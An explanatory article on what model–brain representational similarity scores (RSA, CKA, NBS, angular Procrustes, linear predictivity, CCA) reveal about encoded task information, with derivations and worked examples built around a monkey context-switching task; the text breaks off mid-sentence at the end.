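# What model–brain similarity scores do and do not show about encoded task information

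## What similarity scores measure and what is inferred from them

A model–brain similarity score summarises how closely activity in an artificial neural network matches recorded brain activity when both process the same stimuli. Neuroscientists use these scores to rank networks as models of the brain, and to compare brain areas, individuals and species. Machine-learning researchers use many of the same measures to compare networks. Most scores run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a perfect match). In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered about 100 variants from 14 earlier software packages.

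Researchers often treat a high score as evidence that the network and the brain hold the same information about a task, but the calculation behind the score does not establish this. This is easiest to see in an experiment where everyone agrees on what information the task requires.

### A monkey, a network and a score of 0.95

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, recorded from monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports flexible behaviour. The monkeys had to switch between two rules for judging a field of coloured, moving dots. On each trial, a cue indicated whether to judge the dots' colour (red or green) or their motion (left or right), and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets.

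The correct answer depends on the rule as well as the dots. In an example from *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, the dots are mostly green and drift left, while the green target is on the right. The monkey should look right under the colour rule and left under the motion rule, so something in its brain must differ between the two rules even when the screen is identical.

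Suppose a researcher trains an artificial network on this task, runs it through the same trials, compares its units with the recorded neurons and reports a similarity of 0.95. This is a common procedure. Cloos and colleagues followed it with recurrent networks (networks whose units feed back on one another over time), using the Mante recordings and a second set from a similar task. Which networks came out closest to the brain depended on the measure they used. A score of 0.95 therefore can't be judged without knowing which measure produced it.

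### Response matrices, principal components and decoding

All the common measures start from a *response matrix*, a table with one row per condition and one column per neuron or model unit, with each column centred on its mean. A condition is either a single stimulus or a group of trials whose responses the researcher has averaged. The brain's matrix is $X$ and the network's is $Y$. Each row must represent the same condition in both matrices, but the columns need not correspond, since there is no reason to expect neuron 5 to behave like unit 5.

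For the Mante recordings, Cloos and colleagues averaged the responses of 727 neurons within each of 72 conditions and divided the 750 milliseconds of dot-viewing into 15 time bins. They arranged the data in a table with one row for each condition in each time bin, giving 1,080 rows.

Each row is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the cloud of points is usually much longer in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds those directions. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on down. In matrix terms, write the singular value decomposition $X = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the principal components, the squared singular values $\lambda_i = s_i^2$ are proportional to the variance along each, and the *variance share* of component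 $i$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

A direction with a small share of the variance is a *low-variance dimension*. Real recordings have many of these. Cloos and colleagues needed 448 components to keep 99% of the variance in the Mante data, an average of about 0.2% each.

A *task variable* is a quantity that the animal or network must use to do the task. In the dots experiment, the relevant variables are the colour, the direction of motion, the monkey's choice and the rule in force, which the literature calls the context. *Decoding* means predicting such a variable from the activity. Cloos and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activity and predicts one rule when the sum is above a threshold and the other when it is below. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth,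 repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing once. With two equally common rules, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

Neuroscientists often use only linear decoders because they assume that a single downstream neuron, which also sums its inputs, could read whatever a linear decoder can. A linear decoder can also put a large weight on a direction in which activity varies little. If activity differs reliably between the two rules along such a direction and noise doesn't obscure the difference, the decoder will detect it.

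### The five measures

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed representational similarity analysis in 2008. The usual early reference for linear predictivity is *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014), which found that networks that categorised objects better also better predicted neural responses in a high-level visual area. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment for comparing networks. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) adapted the angular Procrustes distance from the statistics of shape.

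**Representational similarity analysis (RSA).** For each system, compute the distance between every pair of conditions, then correlate the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\!\left(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\right),\qquad D^X_{ij}=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_i$ is row $i$ of $X$. RSA is a family of measures. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes the general form as an inner function that builds each table and an outer function that compares the tables. Researchers vary both. Common inner functions include squared Euclidean distance and one minus the correlation between two response patterns. The traditional outer function is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances.

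The choice of similarity measure can affect scores a little or a lot. In a study of scene perception, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), replacing Pearson's correlation with Spearman's barely changed the scores across brain regions, with the two sets correlating at 0.99. Replacing RSA with centered kernel alignment gave a correlation of 0.91, with higher scores in one high-level visual region and lower scores in early visual cortex.

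**Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA).** For each system, compute the inner product between every pair of conditions, which gives the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and take the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

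The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the right-hand form, each entry of $X^\top Y$ is the covariance of one neuron with one unit, up to a constant. The same number therefore measures both how similarly the two systems arrange the conditions and how strongly individual neurons covary with individual units.

CKA and RSA are closely related methods, though different communities use them. A table of inner products $K$ determines the squared distances, since $D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) showed that RSA with squared Euclidean distances is identical to linear CKA if the distance tables are first centred and then compared by cosine. Without the centring, the lowest possible score changes. For three conditions in two dimensions, it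 is 1/3 for cosine-based RSA and zero for CKA.

**Normalized Bures similarity (NBS).** Take the singular values of $X^\top Y$, add them up, and divide by the sizes of the two matrices:

$$\text{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, which changes how much low-variance dimensions count.

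**The angular Procrustes score.** Rotate the network's cloud of points, with reflections allowed, until it lies as close as possible to the brain's cloud, and measure the angle that remains:

$$\theta(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\arccos\frac{\langle X,\,YQ\rangle}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F},\qquad \text{score}=1-\frac{2\theta}{\pi}.$$

If one system's matrix has fewer columns, it is padded with columns of zeros. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) proves that the cosine of this angle is exactly the NBS. The two scores therefore carry the same information on different scales, so an NBS in one paper can't be compared directly with an angular Procrustes score in another. An NBS of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees and an angular Procrustes score of 0.80. An angular Procrustes score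 of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 4.5 degrees and an NBS above 0.99.

**Linear predictivity.** Find the matrix of weights $B$ that best predicts the neural responses from the model's activity, and report the share of variance that the prediction captures:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

A model with as many independent units as rows can fit any recording perfectly, including its noise. Researchers therefore fit $B$ on some conditions, often with a ridge penalty that discourages large weights, and compute the score on held-out conditions.

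Many papers report a correlation instead of $R^2$. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that a linear map from a network trained to classify objects predicted electrode responses to left-out images with a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.95 in visual area V4 and 0.88 in inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing. Squaring 0.95 gives roughly 0.90 as a share of the variance, so this reported 0.95 is not on the same scale as any of the other 0.95s above.

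### What leaves a score unchanged

Since the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have no natural correspondence, every measure must be unaffected by some differences between the two matrices, the most basic being the order of the neurons. Reordering is a special case of rotation (with reflection allowed), and all five scores stay the same when either cloud of points is rotated or either matrix is multiplied by a positive constant. Only some of the scores also stay the same under every invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others without collapsing any to zero.

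To illustrate the formulas, suppose the brain has two neurons and the experiment has four conditions, one for each combination of choice and rule. The first neuron's activity is 3 above or below its mean, depending on the choice. The second neuron's activity is 1 above or below its mean, depending on the rule. The choice direction therefore accounts for 90% of the variance and the rule direction for 10%. The network has a single unit, whose activity is +3 or −3 depending on the choice and does not vary with the rule. There is no noise.

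| Measure | Rotation | Overall rescaling | Any invertible linear map | Symmetric in $X$ and $Y$ | Toy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (squared Euclidean distances, Pearson) | unchanged | unchanged | changes | yes | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | changes | yes | 0.99 |
| NBS | unchanged | unchanged | changes | yes | 0.95 |
| Angular Procrustes score | unchanged | unchanged | changes | yes | 0.80 |
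| Linear predictivity (no ridge penalty) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged if applied to the predictor, otherwise changes | no | 0.90 for brain from network, 1.00 for network from brain |

The last row shows why the direction of a regression needs stating. The brain's two neurons predict the network's one unit perfectly, while the unit misses the second neuron altogether. Both numbers are correct, and they answer different questions. (Canonical correlation analysis, a symmetric relative of regression, is unchanged by invertible maps on either side.)

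To behave like a distance, a symmetric score must also satisfy the triangle inequality. Williams and colleagues point out that CKA and RSA do not, so two networks can each be close to a third by one of these measures and still be far from each other. The Procrustes angle does satisfy it, which makes it safer for grouping many networks by similarity.

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should change under an invertible linear map. Such a map need not affect what a network does. If one multiplies a layer's activity by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse, the output is the same. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but still argue against measures that are unchanged by every such map. One reason is that such a measure gives the same score to any two representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as the data set has examples.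 The other is that scale carries information. Training by gradient descent depends on the scale of different directions, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components.

Both arguments seem right, and together they imply that a low score is weak evidence that task information is missing. A linear decoder can undo an invertible map just as the next layer can, at least when noise is not the limiting factor. Stretching a network's activity can thus lower its CKA with the brain without removing anything a decoder could read. It is more tempting to infer from a high score that both systems share information.

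### What people conclude from a high score

In the dots experiment, a researcher might offer the 0.95 in support of any of these claims:

- The network's activity predicts the neurons' responses.
- A decoder can read the same task variable, say the rule, from both the network and the brain.
- The network and the brain use the rule in the same way to reach a choice.

The claim about prediction is close to what the score measures. Linear predictivity is a prediction score, and for the other measures "predicts" can loosely mean that the two systems arrange the conditions similarly. The claim about decoding concerns one named variable, which appears in none of the formulas above. The claim about use concerns mechanism, and a decoder could read the rule from two networks with different mechanisms. When the motion rule applies, one network might block the colour evidence before it reaches the decision,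 while another might let it through and discard it later.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) provides terms for the difference between the last two claims. It calls a neural response *sensitive* to a feature if the response carries information about the feature, and *functional* if the rest of the brain uses that information. The paper defines sensitivity as $I(s;r)/H(s)$, the information that the response $r$ provides about the feature $s$ as a fraction of the total uncertainty about $s$. Sensitivity is 0 when the response provides no information about the feature and 1 when the response completely determines it.

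Decoding accuracy is the usual estimate of sensitivity, but it gives only a lower bound. If a linear decoder performs at chance, the activity may still encode the variable nonlinearly.

Functionality is causal, so the direct way to test it is to intervene. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys and shifted the animals' reports toward the direction those neurons preferred. Without an intervention, it is easy to confuse activity that can be decoded with activity that contributes to behaviour. Activity can spread from one brain area to a neighbour that plays no part in the behaviour, and a decoder trained on the neighbour will still do well.

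None of the five formulas includes an intervention, so a similarity score alone cannot establish the claim about use. Pohl and colleagues are also cautious about how much comparisons across systems support claims about representation. They regard comparing brains with networks as perhaps the most powerful application of RSA, but they say it mainly concerns how structures of representations compare, which is separate from the evidence that a given feature is represented at all.

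The remaining step, from prediction to decoding, looks much safer. If the network reproduces the brain's responses so well, we might expect it to also carry the variables that a decoder can find in them.

If a similarity score is perfect, one can infer that a linear decoder can read from the network whatever it can read from the brain. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) note in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* that the full table of distances between conditions captures what information is available to any linear decoder. If CKA, NBS or the angular Procrustes score is exactly 1, the brain and network response patterns are the same up to rotation and overall size, so any decoder that works on the brain will work on the network once its weights are rotated. (RSA needs more care, since a correlation stays at 1 if every distance in one table grows by the same amount.)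 Linear predictivity gives a guarantee in only one direction. If $X = YB$ exactly, a linear decoder can read from the network anything it can read from the brain, but the network may hold more information. These results apply to averaged responses; noise on single trials could still make a variable harder to read in one system than in the other.

Even a perfect model would score below 1 in a real comparison, because recordings are noisy and individual brains differ. Schütt and colleagues estimate the score such a model would reach and call it the *noise ceiling*. Some of the missing 0.05 may therefore come from noise, and some from a real mismatch. When a model comes close to the ceiling, more data is needed to reveal any remaining shortcomings.

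The score also does not show which dimensions make up the shortfall. In the toy example, the rule accounts for all of it. The NBS is 0.95 and the CKA is 0.99, yet a decoder reads the rule from the brain without error and no decoder can read it from the network, because the network's activity is identical under both rules. A high score on these measures therefore does not guarantee the claim about decoding. Cloos and colleagues reached the same conclusion with real recordings, by constructing artificial data sets that scored close to 1 on some measures but encoded the rule less well than the neurons did.

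The toy network could never have learned the dots task, because a network that switches correctly between colour and motion must carry the rule somewhere. This inference rests on the network's behaviour and would hold just as well at a similarity score of 0.3. It doesn't show that the rule is present in the units the researcher compared with the brain, or that a linear decoder could decode it from them.

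A similarity score could be good evidence without being a guarantee. For instance, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between two systems limits how much their decoding can differ on average across many possible variables. But the researcher in the dots example is interested in one variable, the rule. How informative the 0.95 score is about the rule depends on how much of the variance in the recordings the rule accounts for, and on how heavily the chosen measure weights a dimension of that size.

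## Choosing a measure: how much low-variance dimensions count

One way to find out how heavily a measure weights a dimension is to destroy that dimension and see how far the score falls. In monkey recordings, Cloos and colleagues replaced the activity along a single principal component with random noise of the same variance, left the other components unchanged, and scored the altered copy against the original.

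Suppose the rule in the dots task is encoded only along the replaced component. The altered copy is then like a network that matches the brain perfectly except that it has lost the rule, and the drop in the score would be a researcher's only sign of the loss.

### How far CKA and NBS fall

As before, $X = USV^\top$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i = s_i^2$. Column $u_i$ of $U$ holds the activity of every condition along component $i$, scaled to length 1. The altered copy $\tilde X_k$ is $X$ with $u_k$ replaced by a random column $\tilde u_k$ of length 1.

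Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA depends only on the eigenvalues and on the overlaps (inner products) between the two systems' columns:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

An unaltered column has an overlap of 1 with its own original and 0 with all the others. That leaves the noise column. When there are many rows, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction. With $n$ rows the squared overlap averages $1/(n-1)$, which is about 0.001 for the 1,080 rows of the Mante data. Setting these small overlaps to zero removes every term that involves the noise:

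$$\text{CKA}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The numerator of NBS is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top\tilde X_k$. Up to a rotation on each side, this matrix has entries $s_i s_j\langle u_i,\tilde u_j\rangle$, where $\tilde u_j = u_j$ for every column except the $k$-th. Under the same approximation it is diagonal, with $\lambda_i$ in every place except the $k$-th, which holds a zero. The total variance is the same in both matrices, so

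$$\text{NBS}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

The difference is easier to see in terms of variance shares. If $p_i$ is the share of component $i$, the two scores fall by

$$1-\text{NBS}\approx p_k,\qquad 1-\text{CKA}\approx\frac{p_k^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

NBS falls by the share of variance lost, while the fall in CKA depends on the square of that share. Within one data set, losing a component with a tenth of another's variance therefore lowers NBS by a tenth as much as losing the other would, but lowers CKA by only a hundredth as much.

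When a component is replaced, CKA falls less than NBS if the component's share $p_k$ is below $\sum_i p_i^2$, and more if it is above. For example, if a data set has one component of share 0.20 and eighty of share 0.01, then $\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.048$, and replacing the large component lowers NBS to 0.80 but CKA to 0.17. CKA therefore gives a lot of weight to a task variable on a leading component, even one with a modest share, if the rest of the variance is spread over many small components.

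Cloos and colleagues checked the formulas on five data sets, recorded from prefrontal cortex and the frontal eye field during dots tasks, motor cortex during reaching, inferior temporal cortex during object viewing, and early visual cortex during texture viewing. CKA scores closely followed the predicted quadratic curve, and NBS scores the predicted straight line. The smallest data set had only 270 rows (135 trials in two time bins), so the approximation doesn't require a very large experiment. The fit confirms the algebra for realistic distributions of variance, but it isn't evidence about how trained networks differ from brains, because the difference may not be a single, cleanly missing component.

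If the network has no activity along the missing dimension, instead of noise, both ratios are replaced by their square roots because the network's total variance also shrinks. The toy network in the previous section had no activity along the rule dimension, so its NBS was $\sqrt{0.90}\approx 0.95$. With noise in that dimension, the NBS would have been 0.90. The missing rule is therefore harder to notice when the dimension has no activity than when it contains noise, although the rule is equally absent in both cases.

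The square-root version also helps interpret published results. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) deleted the leading principal component of a representation, and its CKA with the original fell to 0.27. Squaring 0.27 gives 0.07, the share of the sum of squared eigenvalues that remained, so the deleted component accounted for about 93%.

### What the arccosine changes

Angular CKA applies to CKA the same conversion that turns NBS into the angular Procrustes score:

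$$\text{angular score}=1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(s).$$

The slope of this function, $\frac{2}{\pi}/\sqrt{1-s^2}$, is 0.64 at $s=0$, about 1.5 at $s=0.91$ and about 4.5 at $s=0.99$, and it grows without limit as $s$ approaches 1. The conversion therefore makes small drops from a near-perfect score look much larger.

For small losses, $\arccos(1-\varepsilon)\approx\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Substituting the two losses from above gives

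$$1-\text{angular Procrustes}\approx 0.90\sqrt{p_k},\qquad 1-\text{angular CKA}\approx\frac{0.90\,p_k}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}.$$

The square root undoes the square in CKA, so angular CKA falls roughly in proportion to the variance share. The angular Procrustes score falls with the square root of the share, and a mismatch in a component with 1% of the variance lowers it by 0.09. A tiny amount of noise can therefore also lower the score well below 1, so a score of 0.9 may be a very good match.

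Switching from NBS to angular Procrustes spreads out the scores near 1 but doesn't change how models rank on a given data set, because the arccosine is monotonic. Switching from CKA to NBS can change the ranking.

"CKA" can refer to different calculations in different papers. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined five code packages and needed 12 names to distinguish the packages' versions of CKA. The versions differ in the kernel (the function that compares two conditions), in the estimator that corrects for limited data, and in whether the code takes the arccosine. They gave widely different scores on one pair of data sets, and no simple conversion turned one version's scores into another's.

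### Two worked examples

Suppose a recording has three components with variance shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the rule lies on the second. The squared shares are 0.81, 0.0081 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.8182. Replacing the second component with noise gives:

- CKA: $0.8101/0.8182 = 0.990$
- NBS: $1-0.09 = 0.91$
- Angular CKA: $\arccos(0.990)$ is 8.1 degrees, so the score is $1-8.1/90 = 0.91$
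- Angular Procrustes: $\arccos(0.91)$ is 24.5 degrees, so the score is $1-24.5/90 = 0.73$

All four numbers describe the same altered copy, from which no decoder could recover the rule. NBS and angular CKA agree here by coincidence. A reader who saw only the CKA of 0.990 would probably conclude that almost nothing was missing. Replacing the third component as well leaves CKA at 0.990 to three decimal places. Cloos and colleagues describe this situation on their project page, where CKA is close to its maximum although the data capture only the first component.

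In the second example, one component holds half the variance, and fifty components with a share of 0.01 each hold the rest. Real recordings often have a similar long tail of small components. The squared shares sum to $0.25+50\times0.0001=0.255$. If noise replaces all fifty small components, CKA is still $0.25/0.255=0.98$, though half the variance no longer matches. NBS is near 0.50, angular CKA is 0.87 and angular Procrustes is 0.33.

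A second network reproduces all fifty small components but has noise in place of the large one. Its NBS is also near 0.50, but its CKA is $0.005/0.255=0.02$. NBS therefore rates the two networks about equally, while CKA rates the first as almost perfect and the second as almost worthless. If the rule is somewhere among the fifty small components, CKA ranks the networks in the wrong order for this question.

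The gap is not peculiar to this example. Harvey and colleagues compared the two measures on randomly generated matrices and found scores that differed by factors of two to three. They also proved limits on how far apart the scores can be, which depend on the ranks of the matrices (the number of independent dimensions in each). For two systems of equal rank $r$, the lower limit is

$$\text{NBS}^2\ \geq\ \frac{\text{CKA}}{r}.$$

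With the 448 components of the Mante data, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees only that NBS is at least 0.05.

The second example needs more rows than the first because its fifty noisy components produce more chance overlap. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected CKA is above zero even for unrelated systems, and that it grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. In the example, chance overlap with 1,000 rows adds only about 0.002 to CKA. It adds more to NBS, because CKA squares the singular values before summing them, which shrinks the small ones, and NBS does not. NBS is about 0.59 with 1,000 rows and 0.53 with 10,000. Gröger and colleagues recommend estimating this baseline directly by shuffling the rows of one matrix many times and recomputing the score.

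NBS or the angular Procrustes score is therefore a better choice than CKA for a task variable with a small variance share, but neither score identifies what is missing. In the first example, an NBS of 0.91 could equally mean that the network has the rule but has lost a tenth of the variance on the first component. A variable's share also depends partly on how strongly a system encodes it and in how many units. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that scaling or duplicating features changes their weight in linear CKA, so two systems can carry the same features and still get an imperfect score.

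### Linear predictivity depends on how the neurons are averaged

A regression that predicts the original recording from the altered copy can reproduce every unaltered component exactly, but the noise does not help predict the missing component, so the unexplained variance is $\lambda_k$. The formula in the previous section pools variance over all neurons before dividing, so $R^2$ falls by the lost share $p_k$, apart from chance overlap. NBS weights components in the same way.

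Many studies instead compute $R^2$ separately for each neuron and then average, so each neuron counts equally, however much its activity varies. How much a missing component lowers the score then depends on the fraction of each neuron's own variance that lies along it. In the toy example, pooled $R^2$ was 0.90, but the average over the two neurons is 0.50, because the network predicts one perfectly and the other not at all.

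Averaging scores over neurons can also hide a loss of information about the rule. If only five neurons in a hundred carry the rule, and the network predicts the other 95 perfectly, the average can't fall below 0.95 and the median is 1, even if those five account for most of the variance in the recording. Averaging neurons equally and weighting them by variance give the same score if the researcher first scales every neuron to the same variance, but this also changes the principal components.

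A ridge penalty can also keep a component that the network contains from adding much to its score, because the penalty shrinks predictions most along the model's own low-variance directions.

### When RSA has the same weighting as CKA

The equivalence between centred RSA and linear CKA, which Williams (2024) set out in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, takes only a few lines to derive. With $K=XX^\top$, the table of squared Euclidean distances is

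$$D=k\mathbf 1^\top+\mathbf 1k^\top-2K,$$

where $k$ is the column of diagonal entries of $K$ and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Centring a table means multiplying it on both sides by $C=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, which subtracts the row and column means. Since $C\mathbf 1=0$, the first two terms vanish and

$$CDC=-2\,CKC.$$

The two centred tables differ only by a factor of −2, which appears in both systems and cancels in the cosine between them. RSA in this form is therefore linear CKA, with the same quadratic weighting.

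Two distances that share a condition have correlated errors, since noise in condition 1 affects both its distance to condition 2 and its distance to condition 3. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, correct for this before taking the cosine. If the noise is independent and equal across conditions, and the distances are computed without cross-validation, the result is again identical to linear CKA. They call the correction whitening, which is confusing here because it evens out the errors in the distances without raising the weight of low-variance dimensions of activity.

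Most published RSA is computed differently. If a researcher correlates squared Euclidean distances with Pearson's formula, as in the previous section, the exact equivalence no longer holds. Something close to the quadratic weighting often remains, because each component still contributes to every distance in proportion to its variance. When the components are independent and their activity has the same bell-shaped spread across conditions, the prediction for a replaced component is the same as for CKA. This is not guaranteed in general. Cloos and colleagues constructed artificial data and found that CKA and this kind of RSA could take largely independent values, as could CKA and RSA with an uncentred cosine.

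Other distances change what counts as variance. The scene-perception study *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* used one minus the correlation between two response patterns, which ignores each pattern's average level and overall strength. If the rule only raised or lowered every voxel's activity by the same amount, it would therefore not change the distances. The researchers attributed the differences between their RSA and CKA scores to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. Williams leaves Spearman's correlation out of the analysis as too hard to treat mathematically, so the weighting in rank-based RSA has to be estimated by simulation on the data at hand.

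### The measures side by side

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is at the opposite extreme from CKA. It finds pairs of directions, one in each system, along which the two are most correlated, regardless of how much variance lies along them. *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models* describes CKA as an extension of CCA that weights activity patterns by their eigenvalues. Without those weights, a component with 0.01% of the variance counts as much as one with 90%. This is a drawback because the smallest components of a recording may be mostly noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when the largest and smallest components differ greatly in size. Whitening the activity before comparing it has the same drawback.

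In the table, $p$ is the variance share of the replaced component, $Q=\sum_i p_i^2$, and $r$ is the number of components. In the first example, the components have shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the second component is replaced. In the second example, one component has a share of 0.50 and fifty have shares of 0.01 each, and all fifty are replaced. The scores leave out chance overlap.

| Measure | Fall in score when noise replaces one component | First example | Second example |
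|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (also called the RV coefficient) | $p^2/Q$ | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| RSA with centred squared Euclidean distances, compared by cosine | $p^2/Q$ | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| RSA with other distances or comparisons | no general formula | varies | varies |
| Angular CKA | about $0.90\,p/\sqrt Q$ for small losses | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| NBS | $p$ | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Linear predictivity, pooled over neurons, no ridge penalty | $p$ | 0.91 | 0.50 |
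| Linear predictivity, averaged over neurons, no ridge penalty | average fraction of each neuron's variance along the component | varies | varies |
| Angular Procrustes score | about $0.90\sqrt p$ for small losses | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | $1/r$, whatever the variance | 0.67 | 0.02 |

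## Giving low-variance dimensions more weight without fitting noise

If a measure gives too little weight to the dimension that carries the rule, the obvious remedy is to weight all dimensions equally. *Whitening* does this by rescaling activity so that it varies equally in every direction. With $X=USV^\top$, whitening divides each principal component by its singular value, which leaves $U$.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) amounts to whitening both systems before comparing them. The correlations between its matched pairs of directions are called *canonical correlations* and are the singular values of $U_X^\top U_Y$. If both systems have $r$ independent dimensions, the NBS of the whitened data is the average of the canonical correlations, and the CKA is the average of their squares.

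### What equal weighting costs

Kornblith and colleagues objected to this kind of measure in 2019, partly because it can make very different networks look alike. If colour accounts for 99% of one network's variance and motion for 1%, and another network has the reverse, CCA gives them a perfect score. That score correctly reflects that a decoder could read the same information from both networks in the absence of noise, but it misses the difference in how they organise their activity.

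Their other objection, that such measures fail when units outnumber stimuli, could easily apply to the Mante recordings. With $n$ conditions, centred data have at most $n-1$ independent dimensions. If a researcher averaged the 727 neurons' responses over time, only 72 conditions would remain, and any network with 71 independent units could get a perfect score.

Chance similarity is a problem well before that limit. For two unrelated systems with $d$ dimensions each and $n$ rows of data, the average squared canonical correlation is about $d/(n-1)$, which is 0.42 for 448 components and 1,080 rows. The chance level for the Mante data is probably higher, because neighbouring time bins are not independent.

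Variants of CCA differ in how much they fit noise. In simulations with unrelated data, Gröger and colleagues found that scores from projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to canonical correlations along high-variance directions, rose towards their maximum once units outnumbered stimuli. Scores from singular vector CCA barely changed with the number of units, because the method first reduces the data to a small, fixed number of principal components. But this step removes low-variance dimensions, so singular vector CCA cannot detect the rule if it lies in one of them.

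Noise can lower the average canonical correlation even with unlimited stimuli. Suppose a researcher records the same hundred neurons twice. The signal has a total variance of 1, split across three components with the shares from the earlier example (0.90, 0.09 and 0.01), and independent noise adds 0.001 to the variance of each neuron. The NBS between the two recordings is 0.91, but the average canonical correlation is only 0.03, because 97 of the 100 dimensions contain only noise.

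Full whitening is therefore best suited to comparing artificial networks with each other, because researchers can run them on many thousands of stimuli without trial noise. For neural recordings, it is worth trying only if there are far more conditions than dimensions and each dimension is reliable.

### Partial whitening

Between no whitening and full whitening there is a continuous range. The shape metrics of Williams and colleagues include a version that replaces each singular value $s_i$ with

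$$\alpha s_i+(1-\alpha),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the data are unchanged, and at $\alpha=0$ they are fully whitened. In the three-component example, with the total variance scaled to 1, the rule's share of the variance rises from 0.09 at $\alpha=1$ to 0.25 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.33 at $\alpha=0$. The smallest component's share rises from 0.01 to 0.18 and then 0.33 over the same values of $\alpha$.

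The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the data. Changing the units so that every activity value is ten times larger lowers the rule's share at $\alpha=0.5$ from 0.25 to 0.12. Researchers therefore need to scale both systems to the same total variance before setting $\alpha$.

The penalty in ridge regression has a similar effect. It multiplies the prediction along each of the model's components by $s_i^2/(s_i^2+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the size of the penalty.

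No value of $\alpha$ is right for every recording. One reasonable approach is to choose the value at which recordings of the same area in different animals match each other best relative to recordings of other areas. Researchers should choose it on separate data before scoring any models, since otherwise it is easy to pick a value that favours a preferred network. It also helps to report scores across the whole range of $\alpha$ to show whether the choice affects which network scores highest. If it does, the ranking depends on how much low-variance dimensions should count, which the data alone can't determine.

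### Why small dimensions are the hardest to measure

Trial noise adds variance in every direction, so it makes up a larger fraction of a small component than of a large one. If the noise variance is 0.001 in each direction, a component with a signal variance of 0.90 is 99.9% signal and one with a signal variance of 0.001 is half noise, but whitening gives both the same weight.

Limited sampling distorts the components too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied the participation ratio, a soft count of dimensions equal to $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the variance share of component $i$. (The same sum determines how far CKA falls when a component is missing.) For $n$ stimuli and $m$ neurons, they found that the measured value $\hat\gamma$ relates to the true value $\gamma$ roughly as

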